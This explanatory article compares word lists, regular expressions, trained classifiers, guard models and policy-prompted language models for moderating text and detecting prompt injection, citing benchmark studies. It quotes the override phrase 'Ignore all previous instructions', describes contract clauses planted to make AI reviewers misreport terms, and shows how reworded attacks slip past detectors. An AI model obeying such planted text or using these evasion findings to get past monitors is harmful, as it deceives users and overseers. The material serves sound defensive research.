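# Keyword filters and hand-written rules compared with language-model safety classifiers

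## How word lists, hand-written rules and language-model classifiers work

Automated content moderation uses software to find harmful text, such as threats, abuse, help with violence, or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Social platforms run it on posts and chat messages. AI companies run it on users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, and some also run it on the documents used to train new models. In the oldest method, matching, a person lists words or patterns and a program flags every text that contains one. Later systems learned from examples that people had labelled harmful or harmless. The newest systems give the text to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and use its output as the verdict.

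A word list costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can read it to find out why it flagged a text. A language model is slower and more expensive, and it is harder to check why it flagged something, but its output can depend on the whole text and on a written policy. Many services run both. The comparison matters to forum users whose messages are removed for no good reason. It also matters to AI safety, because developers use language models to monitor other AI systems, and a monitor that reacts only to alarming words will miss harmful text written in calm language.

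Four invented messages bring out the differences:

- The plain threat: "I will kill you tomorrow."
- The reworded threat: "You won't be breathing by Friday."
- The process question: "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" (A process is a running program.)
- The news report: "Police said the man told his neighbour, 'I will kill you.'"

A moderator who wants to stop threats would remove the two threats and leave the question and the report alone.

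### Matching letters and words

The simplest keyword filter, or blocklist, uses substring matching, which looks for a listed run of letters anywhere in the text. If "kill" is on the list, the filter flags the plain threat, the process question and the news report. It also flags "skillet" and "painkillers", because both words contain "kill". It misses the reworded threat, which contains nothing on the list.

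In 1996 Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet provider AOL, but the registration program rejected his home town, Scunthorpe in northern England, because the second to fifth letters of its name spell an obscenity. After several discussions with AOL's staff, he found that the program would accept "Sconthorpe", according to RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum on computer failures. An AOL spokeswoman told the local newspaper, "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense," according to Tedium (2016), though technicians were working to remove the block. People have since used the term "Scunthorpe problem" for cases where a filter blocks a harmless word because it contains a forbidden string of letters.

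Whole-word matching flags "kill" only where the word stands by itself, so "skillet" passes. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls substring search, which would flag both, much more dangerous. But whole-word matching also misses "killing" and "killed". *Auto Moderation*, the filter on the chat service Discord, where each community sets its own rules, therefore lets moderators choose whether to match each keyword at the start of a word, at the end, anywhere, or only as a whole word. Moderators can also keep an allow list of exceptions.

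None of those settings changes the result for the four messages, because "kill" is a whole word in three of them and absent from the other. The difficulty is that one word has several uses. AOL had the same problem when it banned the word "breast" in late 1995. It gave way after several days of protest by breast cancer patients, according to a newspaper account relayed by the ACLU (1995), an American civil-liberties group.

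### Rules with exceptions

Hand-written rules are more flexible than word lists. Many are regular expressions, which describe a pattern of characters instead of one fixed string; Discord compares a regular expression to "a bunch of keywords all packed into one". *Using Regex with Watched Words*, a guide for the forum program Discourse, gives the example `(t|7)hr(3|e)(4|a)d`, which matches both "thread" and "7hr34d". Reddit's AutoModerator also uses hand-written rules, and Android Authority describes it as looking for specific words, phrases or patterns.

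A pattern can also carry an exception. Basch (2004), on a mailing list for the programming language Python, quotes the manual's illustration: a pattern that matches "Isaac" only if "Asimov" does not follow. Applied to the four messages, the same device gives

`\bkill\b(?! (a|the) process)`

where `\b` marks the edge of a word and the bracket that opens with `?!` cancels the match if its contents come next. This rule flags the plain threat and passes the process question, one message better than the bare list. It still misses the reworded threat and still flags the news report. The author could add a second exception for text inside quotation marks, and then anyone could threaten a neighbour by putting quotation marks around the threat. The first exception leaks too. "How do I kill the frozen process?" trips the rule because a word stands in between, while "I'll kill the process server if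 he comes back" gets through, although a process server is a person who delivers court papers.

Real rules look much like this. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, studied prompt injections in commercial contracts. These are instructions hidden in a document to redirect the AI system that reads it. As a baseline, they wrote five regular expressions from published attack phrasings before scoring any contracts. One matches "disregard", then optionally "all" or "any", then a word such as "previous", "prior" or "above". That pattern catches the textbook attack. Like the reworded threat, another of their attacks contains nothing for the pattern to match. It is a clause providing that any AI system reviewing the agreement shall record that the agreement contains no service-level commitments.

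### Word-count classifiers

A word-count classifier replaces the yes-or-no list with weights. Each word adds to or subtracts from a total, and the program flags the text if the result passes a threshold. In the common version, logistic regression, the total is

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where *x* is the number of times a word occurs, *w* its weight, and *b* a starting value. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training program adjusts them until the scores fit a set of labelled examples as closely as they can.

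Suppose training gave a starting value of −2.0 and these weights: "kill" +2.0, "you" +0.6, "will" +0.2, "frozen" −0.5, "said" −0.7, "police" −0.8, "process" −2.5, and zero for every other word. The plain threat totals 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69, and the news report totals −0.7, which gives 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the methods so far compare as follows.

| Message | Harmful? | "kill" as substring or whole word | Pattern with exception | Word-count classifier |
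| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain threat | yes | flags | flags | flags (0.69) |
| Reworded threat | yes | passes | passes | passes (0.20) |
| Process question | no | flags | passes | passes (0.05) |
| News report | no | flags | flags | passes (0.33) |

Three out of four is a respectable result, but the classifier's total score does not depend on word order. "I will kill you, whatever the police said" contains the same weighted words as the news report, so it gets the same 0.33 and passes. The classifier lowers the score for words that often accompany quotations, whether or not the message is quoting anyone.

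Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built classifiers of this sort to find personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They used 115,737 comments, each labelled by at least ten paid crowdworkers. Counts of short character sequences worked better than counts of words. With logistic regression, switching from words to character sequences raised the AUC, which is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless comment, from 95.55% to 96.24%. Wulczyn and colleagues suspect this is because a misspelt insult still shares many short sequences with the correct spelling. A small neural network using the same character counts reached 96.59%, only slightly better than logistic regression's weighted sum.

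### Guard models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the earlier tokens in order. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) made a safety classifier by further training the smallest version of the company's Llama 2 model on labelled examples in a fixed format. Each input has four parts: a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model first outputs a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", the model lists the violated categories on another line. The probability of the first token serves as a score, so a developer can set a threshold on it, as with a word-count classifier.

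The classifier's verdict can depend on whether it is told to assess the user or the chatbot. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning, one of the six original categories. The other five were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm.

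Inan and colleagues trained the model on about three quarters of the 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled. For some examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list in the input and changed the label to "safe". The same conversation could then be unsafe under one list and safe under another, which pushed the model to use the list as well as the conversation.

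Because the model takes word order into account, it can give different scores to the news report and "I will kill you, whatever the police said". Whether those scores are right has to be tested, and also depends on the categories. The original violence category covers statements that encourage violence or could help people plan it, but it does not mention threats. It also includes statements that "contain slurs", which is a word-list criterion in a language model's instructions.

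Prompt Guard, another guard model from Meta, is a much smaller classifier that detects planted instructions. It takes in a stretch of text, without a list of categories, and returns a score.

### Policy-prompted models

A policy-prompted model takes its definition of a violation from a written policy rather than from labelled examples. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formalises the method as joining an instruction, a policy and the content into one prompt, taking the model's probability that the content violates the policy, and comparing that probability with a threshold. Any capable general model can do this, though some developers train models specifically for the task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two such models, which take a policy and a text and return a verdict with written reasoning.

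ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends laying out a policy as instructions, definitions, what violates, what is safe, and four to six short examples from near the boundary. Early testing favoured policies of 400 to 600 tokens, about a page. A policy for the four messages might define a threat as a statement by the writer that the writer or an ally will hurt someone, in whatever words, and might list technical uses of "kill" and reports of other people's threats as safe. The guide's sample policy, on dangerous stunts, similarly exempts news reporting that gives no detail a reader could copy. A policy can therefore state the distinction between making a threat (use) and reporting one (mention), which no regular expression can reliably capture, although the model still has to apply it.

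Heimann and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude models in this way to look for planted instructions. They instructed the model to answer "true" only if an instruction met two conditions, one about its target and one about its effect. The model's stated confidence came in a few coarse steps, so they could not tune it to an exact rate of false alarms, as one can with a continuous score.

The other drawback is the computing power that reasoning models need. OpenAI reduces it with a cascade, in which small, fast classifiers pick out content that might matter and the reasoning model examines only that. Safety reasoning still took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. A cascade also misses whatever its first stage misses. If that stage is a keyword filter, a threat reworded to avoid the listed words never reaches the language model.

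### When the policy changes

Suppose a platform decides to also ban threats against property, such as "I'm going to burn your car". With a keyword filter, someone adds the word "burn". The change takes effect at once, but the filter also catches harmless messages about how to burn calories, and users complain. With a regular expression, someone writes a new pattern and tests it against old messages. Both methods require someone to guess in advance how people will word their threats.

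A word-count classifier needs new labels and new training when the policy changes, because the policy text is not part of its input. According to OpenAI, a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from what the labelled examples have in common, and collecting enough of them takes time and money. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes the same problem in larger trained models, whose weights mix the understanding of content with the logic of the policy. It proposes that one model write a text summary of the content and a second apply the policy to that summary, so that only the second needs retraining when the policy changes.

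Inan and colleagues tried three ways of adapting Llama Guard to new categories. On a test set from OpenAI with different categories, the unadapted model's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.837, where 1 is perfect. Putting OpenAI's categories into the prompt raised this only slightly, to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. OpenAI's own moderation system scored 0.856. The third method, further training, worked well on a different data set, ToxicChat, where Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training examples to match an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of them.

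Changing a policy-prompted model means editing its written policy, and the wording affects the results. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports that two compact models moderated more accurately with a detailed, automatically researched policy than with bare definitions or a handful of examples. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the models and prompt fixed while moderators update a library of decided cases that serve as precedents. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

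### Counting the errors

*Recall* is the share of harmful texts that a method flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the *base rate* is the share of all incoming texts that are harmful. *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* into their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.

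In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 messages, 5,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.5%. A strict hand-written rule has 20% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, while a more sensitive classifier has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| | Rule | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful messages flagged | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Harmful messages missed | 4,000 | 500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 995 | 19,900 |
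| Precision | 50% | 18% |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The classifier finds four and a half times as much harm as the rule, but more than four in five of its flags are wrong because its 2% false positive rate applies to 995,000 harmless messages. To match the rule's precision at 90% recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.45%. Their F1 scores are almost equal, although no moderator would find the two interchangeable. Plain accuracy is even less useful, because the rule makes 4,995 errors in a million messages, barely fewer than the 5,000 made by a program that never flags anything.

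In many research benchmarks, roughly half the examples are harmful. On a test set with that balance, the same recall and false positive rates give the classifier 98% precision and an F1 of 0.94, compared with an F1 of 0.33 for the rule. A classifier's large lead in F1 on a benchmark can therefore mostly disappear in ordinary traffic.

Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% of comments in a random sample from Wikipedia were attacks. They set their classifier's threshold at 0.425, where wrong flags and missed attacks are equal in number, and got a precision and a recall of 0.63 with a false positive rate of 0.34%. In another sample, of comments from around the times when Wikipedia blocked users for personal attacks, 16.9% were attacks. If the classifier's recall and false positive rate stayed the same on that sample, its precision would be about 97%, solely because attacks were more common.

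The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per chunk or per document. Heimann and colleagues split contracts into chunks and counted a contract as flagged if any of its chunks was flagged. Their median contract had 13 chunks. If each harmless chunk independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, about 12% of harmless contracts of that length would be flagged.

### Wording or function

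The word-count classifier got three of the four messages right, though it is only a list of words with a weight for each. A language model might work the same way on a far larger scale. It could learn an enormous number of suspicious and reassuring phrases in training, including synonyms that no one writing a list would think of, and it would then do well on any test that resembled its training data. Alternatively, its verdict might depend on what a text does, including who threatens whom and whether the writer is making the threat or reporting it. Ordinary test scores can't show which explanation is right, because harmful acts and harmful wording mostly occur together in ordinary text. The test has to separate them by changing the words while keeping the act the same, or the reverse.

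Heimann and colleagues did this with 504 sentences for contracts. They combined six instructions to the reader (five harmful, and a harmless one that asks for an accurate extra fact) with two ways of addressing the reader, two verbs ("must" or "shall"), three openings and seven topics. Opening a sentence with "Ignore all previous instructions." raised the average score from the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the instruction was harmful made almost no difference to this guard, which flagged the harmful instructions half a percentage point less often than the harmless one. Claude Opus 4.8, with the two-part test in its prompt, flagged the harmful instructions 97.9 percentage points more often than the harmless one, and the same opening changed its score by only 0.07.

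## Rules and models tested on the same texts

Detectors have an easier task when they are given a single sentence than when that sentence is part of a long agreement. Heimann and colleagues also ran their detectors on whole contracts, where their five regular expressions compared well with the guard models but poorly with large language models. All three authors work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, which gives them access to real contracts and a commercial interest in the results.

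The researchers tested eleven small guard models that anyone can download and two of Anthropic's Claude models, the mid-priced Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.8. The documents were 683 commercial contracts from the company's own work and 510 public ones that firms had filed with the US financial regulator. Every flag on an unaltered contract counted as a false positive. To measure detection, they inserted nine attacks, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection. Each attack directed an automated reader to give a false answer about the contract's service levels, omit them, or rely on one chosen passage. Four resembled published attacks on chatbots, and five ordinary contract drafting.

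A guard's score often depended more on the contract than on the inserted text. For the guard ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores on the private collection. Heimann and colleagues therefore compared each altered contract with its own original using *paired AUC*, the chance that the altered version scores higher, with ties counting as half. A detector that ignores the insertion gets 0.5, and one that always scores the altered version higher gets 1. Heimann and colleagues also measured recall with each guard's threshold set to allow 1% false positives.

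| Detector | Harmless contracts flagged (private / public) | Paired AUC (private / public) | Recall at 1% false positives (private / public) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five regular expressions | 0.29% / 0% | none (yes-or-no rule) | 22.2%, with no threshold to set |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0% / 0% | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% / 0.2% | 0.73 / 0.66 | 21.3% / 23.9% |
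| PIGuard | 8.6% / 12.0% | 0.70 / 0.80 | 4.6% / 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% / 11.8% | 0.90 / 0.89 | 38.0% / 31.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% / 42.6% | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0% / 2.0% |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% / 100% | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0% / 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.98 / 0.97 | not measurable |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% / 0% | 1.00 / 1.00 | not measurable |

The regular expressions flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. No guard had both fewer false positives and higher recall than the regular expressions. Four guards, including ProtectAI v2 and DistilBERT, flagged between 43% and 100% of harmless contracts at the thresholds their makers recommend. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless contracts but missed nearly all attacks.

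The rules' recall of 22.2% means they caught two of the nine attacks. They caught those two in every contract because both contained a stock phrase on the list, and they missed the other seven in every contract. If all nine attacks had contained such phrases, the same five patterns would have scored 100%.

Horizon Labs' guard, which was trained specifically on instructions planted in documents, had the best paired AUC of the eleven. But inserting harmless text also raised its score. The two harmless insertions were an ordinary clause about notices and a request that any AI system include the contract's effective date in its summaries. On the private contracts, the paired AUC was 0.83 for these insertions and 0.90 for attacks, so much of what the guard detected was that someone had edited the contract.

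A buyer also could not safely pick a guard from this table, because the ranking of guards can change with the subject of the attacks. When the attacks concerned confidentiality instead of service levels, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC on the same 60 private contracts rose from 0.37 to 0.77, while that of another guard, deepset, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

### What sets the guards off

The 504 sentences described earlier, which varied an instruction's wording separately from its purpose, help explain these results. Three guards gave nearly every sentence the maximum score, harmful or not. Of the other eight, only Wolf Defender flagged harmful instructions much more often than harmless ones, with a gap of 27.9 percentage points. Horizon Labs flagged harmful instructions slightly less often than harmless ones. The gap was 94.3 points for Haiku and 97.9 for Opus.

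Some of the guards' scores were counterintuitive. An instruction hidden in a contract usually has to address the software that will read it, yet most guards gave a lower score to a sentence that named an AI system than to one that said "you". Wolf Defender's score dropped by 0.26 on average. Adding either a stock legal preamble or the best-known opening of a chatbot attack raised ProtectAI v2's average score from 0.54 to almost 1.

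The guards' successes were also narrow. PIGuard flagged 61% of the sentences that told the reader to suppress a finding, but between 0% and 21% of those with each of the other four harmful purposes. Of ProtectAI v1's 29 hits, 28 were for suppression. To test whether the guards had learned to recognise suppression in general or only a few phrases that express it, Heimann and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Light write new attacks on four other topics without access to the original ones. Most guards did about as well as before, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse, which suggests that these two rely on particular phrases, as a word list does, although nobody can read the phrases they learned.

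Document length also weakened detection, because the surrounding legal text diluted the signal from an attack. ProtectAI v1 recognised three of the four chatbot-style attacks when each stood alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts containing them. Most guards responded weakly to the five attacks written as contract clauses even without the surrounding text, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 recognised none of them.

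### What the large models added

Both Claude models separated altered contracts from originals almost perfectly, including those where the attack read like a normal clause. Some of their advantage over the guards came from the two-part definition in the prompt, which is close to how the authors sorted their own examples. The guards cannot take a definition as input. A company choosing a product can fairly count the ability to use one as a strength of prompted models, but the comparison does not show how much size or general ability contributes.

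Claude's false positive rates are also based on fewer documents than they appear to be in the table. Haiku's 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three contracts out of 60, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. If Opus's zeros come from the same 60-contract samples, each is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Haiku flagged the harmless request for the effective date in about 80% of the contracts that contained it, but flagged at most 6% of the same kind of request in the sentence test, where each stood by itself. Opus did not flag the request. Perhaps a sentence addressed to a machine looks planted when the text around it addresses the two companies. Whatever the cause, a prompted model can also react to a surface feature, and a test on isolated sentences would have missed this.

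The next test used a cascade in which Haiku read everything and Opus rechecked only what Haiku flagged. This removed the false positives on harmless contracts and on the effective-date request, and kept recall at 90%. The cascade cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, while running Opus on everything cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade. Raising Haiku's threshold to 95% confidence worked less well, because recall fell to 84.4% and Haiku still flagged the harmless request 65% of the time.

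Heimann and colleagues also inserted statements falsely claiming that lawyers had already settled a question or that the relevant terms were in another document. These statements contain no instructions, but they might lead a reader to stop looking. No guard could distinguish them from harmless insertions. The Claude models caught some, and Haiku caught more than Opus did.

### Three contests under one name

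In this study, five patterns performed about as well as small guard models used as downloaded, but much worse than large models given a written definition. A reader could therefore quote it to show either that rules match AI or that AI easily beats rules, depending on which models "AI" refers to. The study did not test a simple word-count classifier trained for the task, which is often the realistic alternative for a developer who cannot afford a large model.

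In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested three layers of Parapet, a filter for prompts sent to language models, on the same 524 texts. One layer has 75 hand-written patterns, another is a classifier that counts sequences of three to five characters, and the third is the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model. The texts were in four languages, and 248 of them were attacks.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
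| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 patterns | 99.2% | 14.1% | 0.25 |
| Word-count classifier | 88.5% | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 88.7% | 44.4% | 0.59 |

The first row probably comes from a larger set. A recall of 14.1% on 248 attacks means 35 hits. With 35 hits, precision is 100% if there are no false positives and 97.2% if there is one, so it can't be 99.2%. The broad result is still believable, since the contract study also found that specific patterns rarely produce false positives but miss most attacks.

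The classifier beat Prompt Guard 2, but only the classifier was trained on data matched to the test. Corll trained it on 5,000 examples from the same kinds of public sources as the test texts, sorted by the same eight attack types and four languages, and checked that no test text was among them. Corll used Prompt Guard 2 as Meta released it, with its standard threshold. The result shows that a simple model trained on matching data can beat a more complex one trained on other data, but not how Prompt Guard 2 would have done after training on the same 5,000 examples.

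Most of Corll's effort went into those examples. In an ordinary collection, attacks and harmless texts differ in incidental ways such as language, length and topic, and a classifier will use any of these differences to tell them apart. Corll therefore paired attacks with harmless texts that were alike in these respects. In an earlier version of the experiment, F1 on the test texts rose from 0.788 with no paired data to 0.837 with only paired data. Classifiers trained on loosely organised data relied on fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential", which pick out texts about sensitive things. With paired data, the learned weights shifted to phrases that try to override instructions or reassign the model's role. Corll describes this as "still sparse lexical modeling, not semantics", since the classifier is still a list of suspicious fragments, though a better one, chosen by a training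 program.

Even a better list runs into the problem of use and mention, seen earlier in the invented news report. In a test on 2,386 harmless documents about security, such as white papers and reports that quote or discuss attacks, the word-count classifier flagged 51.9%. Prompt Guard 2, a small neural model, flagged 21.3%, though a security firm would still switch off a filter that flagged a fifth of its documents. Raising the word-count classifier's threshold reduced its rate to 12.3% but also lowered its recall somewhat.

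Even on the 524 ordinary texts, the classifier wrongly flagged 31 of the 276 harmless ones (11.2%), while Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 5.1%. If 1% of incoming texts were attacks, about 8% of each detector's flags would be correct. The classifier would catch twice as many attacks as Prompt Guard 2 and raise twice as many false alarms.

### Why the recall of rules varies so much

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compares three open-source detection tools on 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. All the attacks were attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Gakh and Bahsi generated 1,000 attacks for each of eleven techniques or combinations of techniques, keeping only those that worked on their test application.

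Each tool combines several detectors, and Gakh and Bahsi scored many of these separately:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rules (in the tool Vigil) | 24.8% | 0% |
| Phrase matching (in Rebuff) | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity to stored attacks | 86–93% | about 1% |
| ProtectAI v2, four settings | 97–100% | 1.4–15.7% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 91% | 50% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 87% | 2.1% |

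The authors had predicted the first figure almost exactly. Three of the eleven groups contained an undisguised order to ignore earlier instructions, so they expected rules that look for such orders to catch 3/11, or 27.3%. The actual figure was slightly lower because some attacks used one verb the rule writers had not listed.

Other rule sets have done far better or worse. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the patterns in a tool called prompt-shield caught 128 of 200 attacks (64%) from an academic benchmark that the developers had not used to write the patterns. Corll's 75 patterns caught 14.1% of the attacks in a different collection. Recall depends on how many attacks in a test use a listed phrase, and it changes when attackers change their vocabulary, so the gap between these results doesn't measure how much better one author writes rules.

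This comparison also includes two prompted OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which judged prompts according to a short written instruction. ProtectAI v2, a small trained guard, beat both, but it had clear advantages. Its makers trained it to detect this kind of attack, whereas GPT-3.5 could not explain what a prompt injection was when Gakh and Bahsi asked. Both OpenAI models are also several generations old. The false positive rate fell from one in two with GPT-3.5 to one in fifty with GPT-4o, using the same prompt and a threshold fitted to each model. Gakh and Bahsi chose those thresholds on the same texts they used for scoring, which inflates the results for both models and for two of the other detectors.

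### The same detector on different tests

ProtectAI v2 looks excellent in that table but nearly useless on contracts. There it flagged 61% of harmless private documents and scored attacked versions lower than the originals more often than higher. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested the same guard on several benchmarks, and its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts) ranged from 0.45 to 0.72.

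They also trained their own detectors on 694 texts and scored them on four tests. The simplest was TF-IDF, a word-count classifier that gives less weight to words found in most texts. In a second version, they added flags for known attack phrasings, which are in effect hand-written rules. The other detectors used neural language models. One relied on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and two were the small models RoBERTa and DeBERTa with further training.

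| Macro-F1 | Same sources as training | Harmful requests and everyday ones | Planted instructions and harmless lookalikes | Large mixed injection benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.81** | 0.67 |
| TF-IDF with phrase flags | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Embeddings | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | **0.72** |
| RoBERTa | **0.95** | **0.75** | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | **0.75** | 0.73 | 0.64 |

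The word-count classifier has the best score in the third column and the worst in the first two. Its third-column score is surprising because the harmless sentences in that test deliberately use words typical of attacks, which should defeat a method based on words. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that the attacks in that test contain other highly distinctive vocabulary. The phrase flags helped on the first two tests but lowered macro-F1 on the third from 0.81 to 0.62, presumably because harmless sentences that resemble attacks triggered them.

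The ranking also depends on how many false alarms a service can accept. If it can flag at most 1% of the harmless lookalikes, DeBERTa catches 35% of the attacks and TF-IDF 23%. None of these rankings is firm, because there were only 694 training texts and results varied widely between repeated runs. The finding that no detector is best everywhere is much more reliable than any single result in the table.

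More training data makes the simple classifiers stronger, but only on texts similar to those they were trained on. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used 43,523 texts from nine collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a chatbot to break its rules. When training and test texts came from the same mixture, the best word-count classifier had an F1 of 0.968, against 0.974 for a fine-tuned version of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. When the classifiers were trained on four collections and tested on the other five, recall fell to 27% or less for the word-count classifiers, 48% for DeBERTa and 67% for Gemma.

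The unfamiliar collections contain many plain requests for harmful help, without the elaborate role-play typical of jailbreaks, so the test changed the kind of text as well as its source. Corll encountered the same problem on one extra test, where the word-count classifier and Prompt Guard 2 each caught only about 21% of the supposed attacks. These turned out to be direct requests for things like bomb-making instructions, which neither detector was meant to find.

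When Majhi and colleagues replaced letters with digits, shuffled characters and inserted invisible ones, the best word-count classifier overtook the language models. It kept an F1 of 0.95, while Gemma and DeBERTa fell to about 0.69 and 0.68. Short character sequences partly survive such changes, as with the misspelt insults on Wikipedia. A language model's ability to use context helps little if misspelling breaks familiar words into tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data.

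Extra training gave neural models no clear lead over word counts on harmless texts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors on 27,093 texts and tried every threshold. None met both of their targets, an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and a false positive rate of at most 10% on security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest false positive rates they could reach were 24.1% for TF-IDF, which uses word counts, 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for the smaller DistilBERT. These differences are well within the variation between training runs. If the two neural models had learned to judge what a prompt does, one would expect them to outperform TF-IDF on these texts in particular.

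### Hate speech, open and implied

Planted instructions are unusual among harmful texts because many attackers copy a small stock of published phrases. Hate speech has a more varied vocabulary, and much of it avoids slurs. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier and several neural models on the same examples. The largest model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion parameters.

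| Data | TF-IDF accuracy | gpt-oss-20b accuracy | TF-IDF macro-F1 | gpt-oss-20b macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets by US extremist groups, much of the hate implied | 65.5% | 75.7% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Posts from Gab and Reddit | 88.9% | 91.9% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 89.7% | 93.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| All three merged | 82.1% | 87.9% | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The language model scored higher on every set, but by very different amounts. On the Gab and Reddit posts, where both methods did well, it gained three percentage points. The accuracies were about as close on Stormfront, but about 89% of those sentences are not hateful, so TF-IDF was barely more accurate than a program that never flags anything. The gap was 0.26 in macro-F1, which gives the hateful and non-hateful classes equal weight.

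Both methods did poorly on implied hate, where a context-sensitive model should have its largest advantage. gpt-oss-20b gained ten points of accuracy there, but its macro-F1 rose only from 0.41 to 0.48. Size seems to have mattered little once a model could use context. RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, came within two points of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on every set. All these models learned from labelled examples, so the study doesn't show how a large model would do with a written policy.

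Nge and colleagues also report that TF-IDF reached 98.2% accuracy on Stormfront after they expanded the data with altered copies of existing sentences, which would put it well ahead of every neural model. The figure is suspect because TF-IDF's accuracy after the expansion equals its macro-F1 on all four sets, which would be expected if the test data had become evenly balanced between hateful and harmless texts. The neural models' scores do not show this pattern. If altered copies got into TF-IDF's test data, the classifier may have been tested on near-duplicates of its training sentences.

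### Speed, cost and the order of the filters

Where a simple classifier is about as accurate as a neural one, speed and price can decide between them. Corll's word-count classifier took 0.13 milliseconds for a typical text, while Prompt Guard 2 took 49 milliseconds, and more than 324 for the slowest 5% of texts. Majhi and colleagues, two of whom work at Trustwise, estimated the cost of a million checks at cloud prices from December 2025. Their cheapest word-count classifier cost $0.17, DeBERTa $7.68 and Gemma $13.54. For a chatbot that receives a billion messages a day, the daily cost would be about $170 with the word-count classifier and $13,540 with Gemma. Even the higher figure may be small compared with the cost of generating the answers, but a delay on every message is harder to accept.

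Those prices make a cascade attractive, and the two studies that built one got opposite results. Majhi and colleagues applied regular expressions first, then a word-count classifier, then a small neural network called Mamba for texts the classifier labeled with low confidence. The regular expressions decided 18% of the familiar texts and cut the average time by a third. But the regular expressions and classifier together had an F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.968 for the classifier alone, because no later stage could correct the regular expressions' mistakes. Adding Mamba raised F1 only to 0.911.

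On the unfamiliar collections, the word-count classifier passed 72% of the attacks with high confidence, so Mamba never received them, and the whole cascade reached an F1 of 0.57. Mamba alone scored 0.98, although its training may have included texts from those collections. Heimann and colleagues' cascade avoided this problem because Haiku tended to flag too much, which Opus could correct by rechecking the flagged texts. A word-count classifier faced with new vocabulary tends to miss attacks instead, and a cascade that forwards only doubtful cases can't correct the misses it made with high confidence.

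## Grading chatbot answers by refusal phrases or by a model

Most of the detectors compared so far check text before a chatbot acts on it, but safety researchers also have to judge what the chatbot writes back. They measure how well it resists misuse by sending it harmful requests and calculating the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Large experiments produce too many answers for people to read. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 574,577 answers in *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*. Researchers therefore use a program, called a grader, to classify each answer as harmful or not.

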